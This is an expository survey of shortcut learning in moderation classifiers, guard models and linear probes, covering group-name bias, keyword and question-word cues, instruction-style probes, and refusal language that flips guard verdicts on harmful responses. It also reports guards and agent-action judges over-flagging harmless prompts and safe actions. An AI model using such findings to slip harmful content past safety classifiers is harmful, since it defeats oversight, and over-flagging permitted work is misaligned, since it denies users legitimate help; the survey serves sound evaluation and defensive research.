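Many different rules can separate the toxic messages in a dataset from the harmless ones, and testing on more messages from the same dataset often doesn't reveal which rules are bad. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a small network trained to sort pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the shapes appeared elsewhere it did no better than guessing. It had learned position instead of shape, since either was enough to sort the training pictures correctly.

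Researchers already knew of such failures under several names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, which is named after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reacting to people's faces. Geirhos and colleagues grouped these failures together as shortcut learning.

### The definition

The field still has no single formal definition of a shortcut, according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026). Some researchers define it by performance, as a feature that works on familiar data and fails when the data change. Others define it by cause, as a feature that goes with the label without helping to determine it. Combining the two gives a definition that suits moderation. A feature s is a shortcut for the label y if:

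- s predicts y in the training data;
- s is not part of what y means under the moderation policy;
- the link between s and y does not hold for the messages the classifier meets in use.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) states the first and last conditions in terms of conditional independence. If c is the content that the policy is about, s is the feature, and y is the label, then P(y | c, s) differs from P(y | c) in training but equals it in use. Once c is known, s still helps predict the labels in training but adds no information in use. In practice, the link between s and y may weaken without disappearing, or it may reverse, and relying on s causes errors in those cases too.

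We can clarify the middle condition by imagining that s changes while the rest of the message stays the same. If the correct label under the policy would never change, a good classifier's score shouldn't change either. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a classifier whose score stays the same counterfactually invariant to s.

Counting how often a feature occurs with a label cannot replace this thought experiment. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) gives an example in which reviewers tend to praise pizza and complain about sushi, so the word "pizza" predicts a favourable review, although swapping the dishes would not change any verdict. If the word "not" is equally common in good and bad reviews, it predicts nothing by itself, yet adding it to a sentence can reverse the verdict. Eisenstein concludes that defining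 spurious features requires knowledge of the task.

The third condition excludes cues that are irrelevant but reliable. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that the brightness of the night sky predicts the size of the tides, because both depend on the moon. Brightness does not affect the tides, but the prediction would usually be right. Bell and Wang also note that no correlation holds in every possible population, so calling a cue unreliable means little without specifying the population. For example, a phrase that reliably indicates toxicity on one chat service can be a shortcut on another.

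A classifier may not use every shortcut feature in its training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for such features in a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies or contradicts the second. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, multiplied the odds of one label by about ten. They edited the pattern out and found that neither of the two models they tested depended on it.

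### Noise, sensitive attributes, imperfect cues and wrong labels

A shortcut still predicts the labels on new messages from the same source, unlike random noise that happens to predict them in training.

A sensitive attribute, such as a writer's religion or sex, is one that a developer has ethical or legal reasons not to use, even if it predicts the label well. It can also be a shortcut, but it isn't one if its link with the label is stable. The broader term "unintended feature" covers both sensitive attributes and shortcuts.

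Some cues are legitimate but imperfect. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish them from irrelevant ones with two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that a message with the feature and the label would lose the label if the feature were different.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a message with neither would gain the label if someone added the feature.

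A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency. The word "bomb" in "How to make a bomb", one of the Qwen team's paired prompts, is necessary to the harm, since replacing it with "cake" makes the request harmless. But it is far from sufficient, because people also write about bombs in history essays. Joshi and colleagues found that removing a necessary feature from a model's internal representation significantly hurt its performance, so a developer who removes every imperfect cue as a shortcut will damage the classifier.

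A classifier that disagrees with a wrong label is right. Scattered label errors mostly add noise, but consistent ones can create a shortcut. Suppose annotators mark every message with a swear word as toxic, although the policy allows swearing. Swearing then predicts the recorded label, and a classifier that learns the annotators' mistake will be scored as correct on a test set labelled by the same people. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, found many annotation errors in a widely used collection of tweets. They concluded that correcting biased labels works better than trying to remove the bias in training, though they tested correction only in a small trial with machine-generated labels.

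### How a phrase can outweigh the content

A small example shows why training can favour a shortcut over the content. Half the training texts are harmful. A phrase typical of one data source occurs in 90% of the harmful texts and 10% of the harmless ones. A content cue, such as a request for a dangerous procedure, points to the correct label 80% of the time, and within each class the two cues err independently. The best classifier for these data adds up the evidence as log-odds:

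log-odds of harm = ± ln(0.9/0.1) ± ln(0.8/0.2) = ± 2.20 ± 1.39

Each sign is plus if the cue points to harm and minus if it doesn't. A logistic regression with the cues coded as +1 and −1 would learn the weights 2.20 and 1.39. The last two columns show the share of harmful texts that have each combination of signs, first in training and then in use. In use, the phrase occurs in half of the harmful texts and half of the harmless ones.

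| Phrase | Content cue points to | Log-odds | Estimated chance of harm | Harmful texts, training | Harmful texts, in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Harm | 3.58 | 97% | 72% | 40% |
| Present | No harm | 0.81 | 69% | 18% | 10% |
| Absent | Harm | −0.81 | 31% | 8% | 40% |
| Absent | No harm | −3.58 | 3% | 2% | 10% |

The classifier flags the first two rows, so it follows the phrase whenever the two cues conflict. Its training accuracy is 90%, the same as the phrase would achieve alone, because the content cue changes only how confident the estimates are. In use, accuracy falls to 50%, while a classifier that used only the content cue would still reach 80%. The average cross-entropy loss rises from 0.25 to 0.88, which is worse than the 0.69 from giving every text a 50% chance of harm. AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.65. It stays above 0.5 because the content cue still helps rank texts within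 each group, those with the phrase and those without it.

Small changes to the training data can prevent the failure. If the phrase occurred in 75% of harmful and 25% of harmless training texts, its weight would be ln 3, or 1.10, and the content cue would outweigh it whenever the two disagreed. Adding a second, independent content cue of the same quality would also be enough, because two agreeing content cues add up to 2.77. Accuracy in use would be 80% in both cases. An embedding contains many overlapping cues of both kinds, so real classifiers seldom fail as completely as this one.

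The calculation is a special case of a formula in *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which splits the probability of a label into three factors: one for the content, one for other attributes given that content, and one for how common the label is. In log-odds the factors become a sum, and the last term is ln(b/(1 − b)) for a base rate b. This term is zero with balanced classes and −2.57 at ToxicChat's base rate of 7.1%.

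### Words, style and topic

A shortcut in text need not be a fixed phrase. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, distinguish three classes, which they divide into seven types:

- Occurrence shortcuts depend on the presence of a single term, any of several synonyms, or any word from a category, such as the names of countries.
- Style shortcuts depend on how formal the language is or whose writing it resembles.
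- Concept shortcuts depend on which subjects the text mentions, or on an opinion about one subject that usually goes with an opinion about another.

In moderation data, a style shortcut could arise if the harmful examples came from a forum and the harmless ones from business emails. If most harmful examples were about chemistry and most harmless ones about cooking, a classifier might learn a concept shortcut and flag a question about the periodic table.

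Zhou, Tang and colleagues built each type of shortcut into collections of reviews. For the single-term shortcut, they added the word "honestly" to a share of Yelp reviews that rose by 25 percentage points per star, from none of the one-star reviews to all of the five-star ones. They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, and tested it on reviews with the same pattern and on reviews with the pattern reversed.

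| Shortcut | Dataset | Accuracy, same pattern | Accuracy, pattern reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single term | Yelp | 63.4% | 36.4% |
| Synonyms | Yelp | 63.5% | 44.8% |
| Category of word | Yelp | 65.0% | 38.1% |
| Formal or casual style | Yelp | 60.8% | 41.5% |
| Style of a particular author | Yelp | 60.4% | 33.3% |
| Mention of a subject | Beer reviews | 78.8% | 66.4% |
| Opinion on a related subject | Beer reviews | 91.2% | 69.5% |

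The country and city names in the category test did not appear in training, so BERT had learned something more general than a word list, and deleting known trigger words would not have removed that cue. Deleting words would not remove an author's style either, because style is spread over the whole text. Reversing the pattern is a harsh test, however. In the toy example above, it would reduce accuracy from 90% to 10%, while a real change of users or sources would more often only weaken the link between the cue and the label.

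### Three kinds of change

A classifier may do worse in use for several reasons, and some of them have nothing to do with shortcuts.

The first is a change in the distribution of messages, P(x), which depends on who writes and what they write about. A chatbot might attract more students, or more people asking about recipes. If the source-specific phrase still occurred in 90% of harmful messages and 10% of harmless ones, the toy classifier would remain 90% accurate, and nobody would notice the shortcut. A real classifier might do worse simply because it had been trained on few messages about the new topics.

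A shortcut is exposed directly when the cue's frequency among harmful or harmless messages, P(s | y), changes, as in the last column of the toy example. This often happens with a new user population, for instance one that uses the phrase in ordinary conversation. If the policy stays the same and judges messages only by their text, P(s | y) can change only because the distribution of messages, P(x), has changed. A test on new users therefore reveals a shortcut only if the cue no longer predicts the label in their messages.

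The third is a change in the rules, P(y | x), which gives the same text a different label. *Case as Judge* (2026) introduces a dataset of 50,000 notes in which a policy change altered 10,000 labels. A classifier that had learned the old rules perfectly, without any shortcuts, would now mislabel a fifth of the notes. So when a classifier's rules are fixed, a drop in accuracy after a policy change is poor evidence of a shortcut. A model that receives the policy as text should adapt, but *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports that existing image guardrails often recognise risky content and still don't reliably follow a changed policy. This shows that their verdicts depend too little on the rules, but it doesn't show which cues they depend on instead.

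A lower base rate also reduces precision, even when the classifier uses no shortcut. The standard correction, which *Shift Happens* (2021) describes, uses Bayes' theorem to adjust the estimated probabilities. In the toy example, that means changing only the base-rate term.

### Swearing, group names, weapon words and apologies

Whether swearing is a shortcut depends on the policy the classifier enforces. If a homework helper bans swearing, then swearing is itself a violation. If a policy bans insults, swearing is a legitimate but imperfect cue, because people also swear without insulting anyone. If a policy covers only requests for harmful help, swearing is irrelevant to it, and is a shortcut if it predicts the label in training but not in use. Swearing is often strongly correlated with the label in training data. The correlation between swear words and the toxic label was 0.67 in the 86,000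 tweets that Zhou, Sap and colleagues studied.

Neutral names of minority groups had a correlation of only 0.04 with the toxic label in those tweets, partly because just 4.4% of the tweets contained such a name. Tweets that did were still labeled toxic about ten percentage points more often than other tweets. Under a hate speech policy, the name can be necessary to the violation, because an attack on a religious group would break the rule and the same sentence about Mondays would not, but it is far from sufficient. It may also fail the third condition, since Bell and Wang note that minority groups do receive more abuse and that this link is stable. A classifier that relies on the name would then not be using a shortcut in the strict sense, yet it would wrongly flag people who mention their own identity. Treating the name as a sensitive attribute explains this harm better than treating it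 as a shortcut.

Researchers disagree about whether words associated with danger are shortcut features. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) counts words such as "vulnerability" and "exploit" as shortcuts because they are common in safety datasets but also appear in harmless prompts. Many of these words are instead necessary features under the test of Joshi and colleagues. The name of a weapon, for example, helps determine whether a request for instructions is dangerous, so a classifier should use it together with the rest of the sentence. The shortcut is treating the word alone as proof of harm. Hiding the word from the classifier would be the wrong fix, because the classifier needs it to judge the request.

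A chatbot's apology can be a shortcut for one label and a legitimate cue for another in the same dataset. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined WildGuardMix, the training data of the guard model WildGuard. Of its 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, 10,651 are refusals, all labeled "unharmful". In another dataset, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". The imbalance is probably there because developers, like the Qwen3Guard team, often get harmful responses from models without safety training and harmless ones from chatbots that tend to refuse. An apology is good evidence that the chatbot refused, which WildGuard also has to detect, but the rest of the response can still be harmful. Since WildGuardMix has no refusals labeled "harmful" among its responses to harmful prompts, a linear probe trained on them would keep increasing the weight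 it gives the apology unless training penalized large weights.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) explain in *Safer or Luckier?* that if most safe responses in a dataset contain an apology, a judge's agreement with human labels cannot show whether the judge recognises safety or apologies.

### How far the definition depends on the policy

The same feature can be a shortcut under one policy and not under another, because a shortcut is by definition not part of what the label means, and the policy determines that meaning. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of a classifier that separates landbirds from waterbirds. The background is a spurious cue if the task is to identify the bird by its body, but if the task is to classify the bird by its habitat, the background is the relevant feature and the body becomes the spurious cue.

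Published research reflects this dependence on purpose. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers on spurious correlations and recorded why their authors considered a correlation undesirable:

- In 126 papers, it did not generalise.
- In 104, it was irrelevant to the task.
- In 80, using it was harmful.
- In 53, a person would not have used it.

Only 12 papers relied on a causal definition. Each of the four common reasons requires deciding what the model is for, and Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder".

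Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the policy, but this makes no practical difference for cues that are irrelevant under any reasonable policy. No operator would ban a message because it came from a particular dataset or contains a stock phrase from that dataset. *DeShortcut-Align* gives the example of formatting marks that chat software adds around a message. Joshi and colleagues created an artificial case by adding two exclamation marks to sentences with one particular label.

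Some cues are shortcuts under any moderation policy, but fewer than one might expect. Message length, for instance, is irrelevant to hate speech, but a rule against flooding a chat with text could depend on it. The cues that are shortcuts under any policy mostly come from how someone assembled the data. Other cues, such as swearing or group names, reflect real patterns in what people write, and whether they are shortcuts usually depends on the policy.

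*Competency Problems* (2021) goes much further, arguing that in any language understanding task, every correlation between a simple feature and the label is spurious, because context can always change what a word contributes. Eisenstein accepts the point about context but objects to treating all such correlations alike. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict a favourable review, but reviewers who dislike pizza are much easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint. Groups of people are more likely to differ in how often they mention something than in what they mean by a word.

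A company that sells one classifier to many services can therefore remove dataset phrases and formatting cues for all of them. It cannot do the same with swearing, because the homework helper needs the classifier to react to swearing and a service for adult fiction writers probably doesn't.

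## Shortcuts documented in moderation models

A classifier may not learn every shortcut its training data offers, so researchers test for a shortcut by changing the cue in a text, keeping the rest the same and comparing the classifier's scores. In such tests, moderation models have reacted to the names of minority groups, dangerous-sounding words, the phrasing of instructions and the apologies of chatbots. Cues that reveal which dataset a text came from probably contribute to several of these results, though tests on sources absent from the training data measure their effect more directly.

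### Why a correlation is not enough

Suppose a classifier flags 60% of messages with swear words and 5% of the rest. These rates don't show whether it relies on the swear words themselves or on the threats and insults that often come with them.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, distinguish three findings, from weakest to strongest:

- The cue alone predicts the labels.
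- The classifier's verdicts go with the cue.
- Changing only the cue changes the verdicts.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested guards that approve or block the actions of AI agents, but the same logic applies to chat. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a prompted judge, blocked safe actions 74 percentage points more often when the record contained a tag that marked text from outside sources. They then renamed the tag in 64 records and kept the text inside it. Blocking fell by only 8 points, and with GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge it did not change. The new tag still marked the text as coming from outside, so this test measures the effect of the tag's name, not its meaning. The 74-point difference therefore greatly overstates how much the name mattered.

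A judge like Haiku can also give different answers to the same input, so Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran every version three times and included a placebo edit that changed only the spacing. The 8-point effect remained after they subtracted the effect of the placebo.

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a minimal pair, two texts that differ in a single respect. A toxicity model trained on Wikipedia comments rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. The paper's standard is counterfactual invariance with a small tolerance ε, under which a classifier f should satisfy |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every permitted edit x′.

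Deciding which edits to permit is difficult. "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" also differ by one word, but only the first uses the word as an insult, so a good classifier should score it as more toxic. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric. They reduced the problem by analysing harmless comments separately, since swapping one group's name for another's in a harmless comment seldom turns it into an attack.

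An edited text is a fair test only if the policy gives it the same label as the original. The edit should also change nothing else that matters, which can require more than one substitution. Replacing "Christians" with "Jews" in "Christians go to church" makes the sentence odd, and the classifier may react to the oddness rather than to the group named. A fair pair would change "church" as well.

An unchanged verdict after removing a cue is weaker evidence of whether the model uses that cue than a changed verdict. The score may have moved without crossing the threshold, or another cue in the message may have made up for the missing one.

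Two widely used test sets use contrasts of this kind. HateCheck contains short hateful sentences and harmless ones that use similar words or name the same groups. XSTest contains 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill a Python process", and 200 harmful ones.

### Names of groups

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known case, a neural network trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but 0.5% of all comments, and "homosexual" appeared in 0.8% of the toxic comments but 0.2% of all comments. Other group names, such as "atheist" and "feminist", were no more common in toxic comments than elsewhere.

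To measure the effect, Dixon and colleagues created 77,000 sentences by inserting 51 identity terms into templates, half toxic ("I hate all ...") and half harmless ("I am a ... person, ask me anything"). They then added up the differences between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate.

They then retrained the network with 4,620 extra passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to supply harmless uses of the terms most over-represented in toxic comments. The total difference fell from 74.1 to 52.9. In a control with 4,620 randomly chosen passages, it rose slightly, to 77.7. A single model's total across the 51 terms could not exceed 51, so these figures probably cover all ten models trained in each condition. If so, the average gap per term fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10. AUC on ordinary comments stayed at 0.96.

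The control makes this unusually good evidence about where a shortcut came from, because the model's behaviour changed when the balance of the data changed, but not when data was merely added. More than two thirds of the disparity remained, however, perhaps because encyclopedia prose doesn't sound much like people talking about themselves.

An ordinary AUC can hide this kind of bias. If a model adds the same amount to the score of every comment containing "gay", it will still rank the toxic comments in that group above the harmless ones. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) therefore compares harmless comments that contain a term with toxic comments that don't. An early version of the Perspective model did poorly on this comparison for "homosexual", "gay" and "lesbian", although it separated toxic from harmless comments well within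 every group. A later version reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

Names of individuals can shift the score too. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019), a toxicity model scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90, and the same sentence about Katy Perry at 0.80, Taylor Swift at 0.74 and Rihanna at 0.69. A service with a threshold of 0.7 would flag the first three sentences and allow the fourth. A writer's dialect can also affect the score, and tests on new user populations can measure this effect.

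### Dangerous words and question words

Guard models learn from far more varied data than those early networks, but much of that data comes from language models, which tend to repeat themselves. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for words that predict the label in the training data of the guard model WildGuard. They ranked each word w for each label y by local mutual information:

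LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log(p(y | w) / p(y))

The first factor measures how often the word and the label occur together, and the second measures how much the word raises the chance of the label. Suppose half of all prompts are harmless. A word that occurs in a fifth of prompts, 80% of them harmless, scores 0.16 × ln 1.6, or about 0.075. A word that occurs in one prompt in a thousand scores only 0.0007, even if every one of those prompts is harmless. The measure therefore gives more weight to common words, which have more influence on training.

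The five strongest signs of a harmless prompt were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". In WildGuard's data, harmless prompts tend to be questions and harmful ones tend to be commands that start with words like "Write" or "Create". A policy would rarely treat this difference as relevant. In an example from Tasawong and colleagues, a guard marked a prompt for a social media campaign about obesity as harmful, though the prompt was labelled safe.

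To test whether guards use such words, they randomly sampled up to 100 of the words most associated with harm and listed them without forming sentences. WildGuard and NVIDIA's NemoGuard flagged these lists more often than lists of random vocabulary, and flagged longer lists more often. The words alone can therefore trigger a flag, but nobody writes messages like that, so the test is weak evidence of how much the words matter in ordinary prompts.

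The two middle columns of the benchmark results show what share of the words in each benchmark's harmless prompts are associated with harmless or harmful prompts in WildGuard's training data.

| Benchmark | Words associated with harmless prompts | Words associated with harmful prompts | WildGuard's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard's training data | 33.0% | 16.5% | – |
| XSTest | 29.4% | 13.2% | 98.4% |
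| WildGuardTest | 17.5% | 27.6% | 92.6% |
| OR-Bench | 14.6% | 29.8% | 39.9% |
| ToxicChat | 10.7% | 23.8% | 57.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7.3% | 26.3% | 58.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7% | 31.2% | 68.8% |

Tasawong and colleagues point out that precision is highest on XSTest, whose harmless prompts most resemble the training data. The rest of the table fits their explanation less well. WildGuardTest and OR-Bench have almost the same mix of words, yet precision is 92.6% on one and 39.9% on the other. JailbreakBench has the most unfavourable mix, but its precision is in the middle. Precision also depends on how many of a benchmark's prompts are harmful, so the last column reflects more than the guard's mistakes.

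XSTest's harmful questions are a better check. They contain more of the words associated with harmless prompts (36.2%) than the harmless training prompts do. A guard that mostly counted such words would miss nearly all of these questions, but WildGuard caught 91.5%. Keywords evidently influence WildGuard's verdict but don't decide it alone.

Over-flagging is severe on OR-Bench, where the harmless prompts sound harmful. WildGuard wrongly flagged about three harmless prompts there for every two harmful ones it caught, and the other five guards compared had precision between 38.6% and 72.5%. Newer guards haven't solved the problem, as Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B's results on the hardest OR-Bench prompts show. These rates alone don't prove that a shortcut is responsible, because a guard that uses the whole prompt can also misclassify it.

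Tasawong and colleagues tried to cancel the keywords' influence. They shuffled each prompt's words, which destroys most of the meaning but keeps the keywords, and subtracted a fraction of the shuffled prompt's score from the original score. With the full correction for words associated with harm, WildGuard's average precision rose from 69.2% to 75.0%, but recall fell from 93.6% to 86.3%. The best setting raised F1 only from 79.6 to 80.8. Correcting for words associated with harmless prompts raised recall slightly but lowered precision and F1.

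One would expect this trade-off if many of the keywords are legitimate but imperfect cues and some of the guard's correct classifications depend on them.

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports a similar shortcut in defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads). Adding one word or symbol typical of attack data to harmless text raised false refusals by up to 50%.

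### The style of an instruction

Linear probes did much worse than WildGuard on XSTest. WildGuard's precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 3 of the 250 harmless questions. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that linear probes flagged 40% to 80% of these questions.

Wang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the hidden state at the last token in open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. Each training set contained up to 500 examples from one collection of harmful requests and up to 500 from one collection of ordinary text. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same two collections.

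Naive Bayes, which only counts words and short phrases, scored between 84% and 100% on the same tests, and mostly above 95%. The collections were therefore easy to tell apart by their wording, but the probes didn't necessarily rely on it, because two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways.

To test whether the probes detected harm or only sentence patterns, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar and length, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Across four collections and three models, the probes classified only 8% to 37% of the rewrites as harmless. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites so that they no longer followed the original sentence patterns, the probes classified 83% to 100% as harmless.

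The table shows the results for AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions. For the last column, the probe was trained on a different harmful collection, BeaverTailsEval, with no AdvBench requests in its training data. The ordinary text came from Alpaca in every column.

| Model | Accuracy on familiar data | Harmless rewrites passed | Paraphrased rewrites passed | AdvBench requests caught after training on BeaverTailsEval |
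|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% | 43.4% |

For all three models, the probe trained on AdvBench flagged at least 73% of the harmless rewrites, while the probe trained on other harmful requests caught fewer than half of the original AdvBench requests. The probes evidently responded more to whether a request resembled their training data than to whether it was harmful.

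The shortcut probably comes from how Wang and colleagues assembled the training data. All the harmful texts came from one collection and all the harmless ones from another, so a probe could use any difference in style between the two to predict the label, and nothing in the training data penalised it for doing so.

Wang and colleagues go further and describe such pattern-learning as inherent to probing, because a support vector machine, logistic regression and a small neural network all failed on the rewrites. But all three learned from the same confounded data, so the training set may be at fault rather than probing itself. A probe trained on harmful and harmless requests written in the same style might do much better. The probes also had at most about a thousand training examples, whereas Alfano and colleagues trained theirs on a million passages.

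Some of the rewrites were also odd. GPT-4o was instructed to use similar-sounding replacements, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". The paraphrases changed vocabulary, sentence structure and the source of the text together, so "instruction style" may be too specific a name for what the probes detected.

When Wang and colleagues asked the language models themselves, the models correctly classified at least 96.5% of the harmful requests and 99.8% of the ordinary texts. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tried to make that ability available to a probe. They added an instruction to classify the message, then used the hidden state at the end of the instruction as the probe's input. For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised AUC on unseen datasets by an average of 3.8 points. An instruction with the meaningless labels A and B raised it by 3.6, so the gain did not come from words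 like "malicious". David and Fomin do not claim that the improved probe recognises harm.

### A chatbot's refusal

Guards that check responses can use whether the chatbot appears to have refused, a cue that guards for prompts don't have. Feng and colleagues' audit had shown that WildGuardMix labels every refusal of a harmful prompt "unharmful", so they tested whether guards had learned to treat refusal language as a sign of safety.

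Feng and colleagues took 282 responses that people had labelled harmful, added refusal language to each without changing the harmful content, and counted how often a guard's verdict switched from harmful to harmless. They did the same with neutral sentences, since any added text might affect the verdict. They tried several refusal wordings and an equal number of neutral ones on each response, and counted it as reversed if any of them changed the verdict.

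| Guard | Training data | Reversed by refusal language | Reversed by neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The percentages refer to all 282 harmful responses, including those a guard missed before the edit. WildGuard originally caught 67.4% of the 282, so refusal language reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. The edit is a fair test by the standard above because the harmful content remains in the response and the correct label doesn't change.

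The guards trained on Aegis2 were barely more sensitive to refusals than to neutral text. The dataset's developers added 5,200 synthetic safe responses, many of which offer other help, explain the danger or steer the conversation elsewhere. Training on such varied examples of harmless responses should make a guard less dependent on apologies.

The order of the results matches the audit but does not prove that the imbalance caused the shortcut, because the guards also differ in their underlying models and training methods. Dixon and colleagues settled a similar question by retraining one network on a corrected dataset, but Feng and colleagues did not run that experiment. They also found a weaker form of the shortcut in Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose training data are not public. Within each family, the smaller versions were generally more affected.

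The guards often changed their verdict on harm while still classifying the chatbot's response as compliant, so treating the response as a refusal can explain only some of the reversals. Five of the nine guards in the study also label whether a response is a refusal, and that label switched in only 19% to 66% of their reversed verdicts, depending on the guard.

This partial separation suggested that the shortcut could be removed without making guards unable to recognise real refusals. Feng and colleagues froze each guard's weights and added a trainable on/off switch to every attention head and neuron, which are small components of a language model's layers. They trained the switches to find a small set of components that the guard should not need for its original correct verdicts, but that should reproduce its mistaken ones when all the other switchable components were off. The training data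 were at most 300 reversed verdicts and 150 ordinary examples. They then permanently disabled the selected components, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the total.

Across seven guards, the average share of reversed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. On BeaverTails, a dataset not used to choose the components, it fell from 17.0% to 4.0%. For the five guards that report refusals, the F1 score for recognising refusals changed by at most 2.1 points.

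Average F1 for harm hardly changed either, going from 75.3 to 75.0, but recall rose from 71.6% to 76.7%, so precision must have fallen. In the smallest Llama Guard 3 model, precision fell from about 70% to 56%. The intervention thus made most guards more likely to flag responses in general, which by itself would prevent some reversals. This can't fully explain the drop in reversals, because the smallest Qwen3Guard's reversals fell from 8.9% to 0.4% even though it became slightly less likely to catch harmful responses.

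The result also depends heavily on which parts of the model the method can disable. When Feng and colleagues allowed it to disable only neurons in WildGuard, the reversals disappeared, but F1 for harm fell from 76 to 42. After using this repair, an operator would have to measure false positives on ordinary traffic as well as the reversals it was meant to prevent.

### Searching for cues nobody suspected

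All of these studies began with a researcher's suspicion about a particular cue. UNMASK, the system by Ravuru and Srivastava, automates the suspicion as well as the test. It works in six steps:

1. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. For each one it writes a short program that checks whether a text contains the pattern.
2. A second language model checks the programs against sample texts and sends faulty ones back for correction. The system also merges near-duplicates.
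3. The programs run on several thousand labelled texts. A statistical test picks out patterns that go with a label more often than chance would explain, with a correction for the number of patterns tested. The patterns must pass again on a separate part of the data.
4. The system looks at texts where the pattern points to the wrong label, such as harmless comments that contain a pattern typical of toxic ones. If the classifier makes more mistakes there than on texts without the pattern, the pattern goes on to the next step.
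5. A language model edits the pattern out of real texts and tries to keep their meaning. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and the second model confirms that the label should stay the same. Failed edits go back for another attempt.
6. The system compares the classifier's probabilities before and after the edit. It counts the cue as used if the probability of the associated label falls by more than a set minimum and the fall is statistically significant.

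Ravuru and Srivastava applied UNMASK to CivilComments, a collection of online comments with toxicity labels, and to BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models trained on it. The first step produced 1,695 candidates. Merging and checking reduced these to 223, and the statistical stage chose the ten strongest. Six of the ten contained names of religious, racial or sexual groups, although the system had no access to the dataset's identity labels. Word statistics alone would have missed them, because the ten single words most associated with toxicity were all insults.

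Both models passed the test for use on all ten cues. These are some of the results for BERT:

| Pattern removed | Average fall in the estimated probability of toxicity |
|---|---|
| Derogatory words such as "idiot" | 66.8 points |
| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | 52.1 points |
| Terms for sexual orientation | 49.4 points |
| Religious keywords | 43.0 points |
| Frequent use of "you" | 39.7 points |
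| Interjections | 24.3 points |

These figures are upper limits because the system removed patterns together when a comment contained several, so each pattern's figure includes some of the effect of the others. On BERT, interjections failed a stricter test that removed only them.

Insults have the largest effect but are the least convincing example of a shortcut. Under most policies against abuse, calling someone an idiot is part of what makes a comment toxic, and it is hard to remove the insult without making the comment milder. An audit of 100 accepted edits found that 94 had kept the correct label, but failures are to be expected among edits that remove insults. Group names are stronger evidence of a shortcut, since a comment can usually stay just as hostile or harmless without them.

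Film reviews gave the opposite result. UNMASK found ten strongly predictive word patterns in each of two collections of reviews, including words like "excellent" and "stupid". Thirteen of these patterns were common enough to test, and the test did not find that BERT used any of them. Removing a pattern changed BERT's estimates by less than one point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the opinion that the label records. If an edit replaces "excellent" with other praise, the classifier can still detect that the reviewer liked the film, so the result does not mean that BERT ignores the word.

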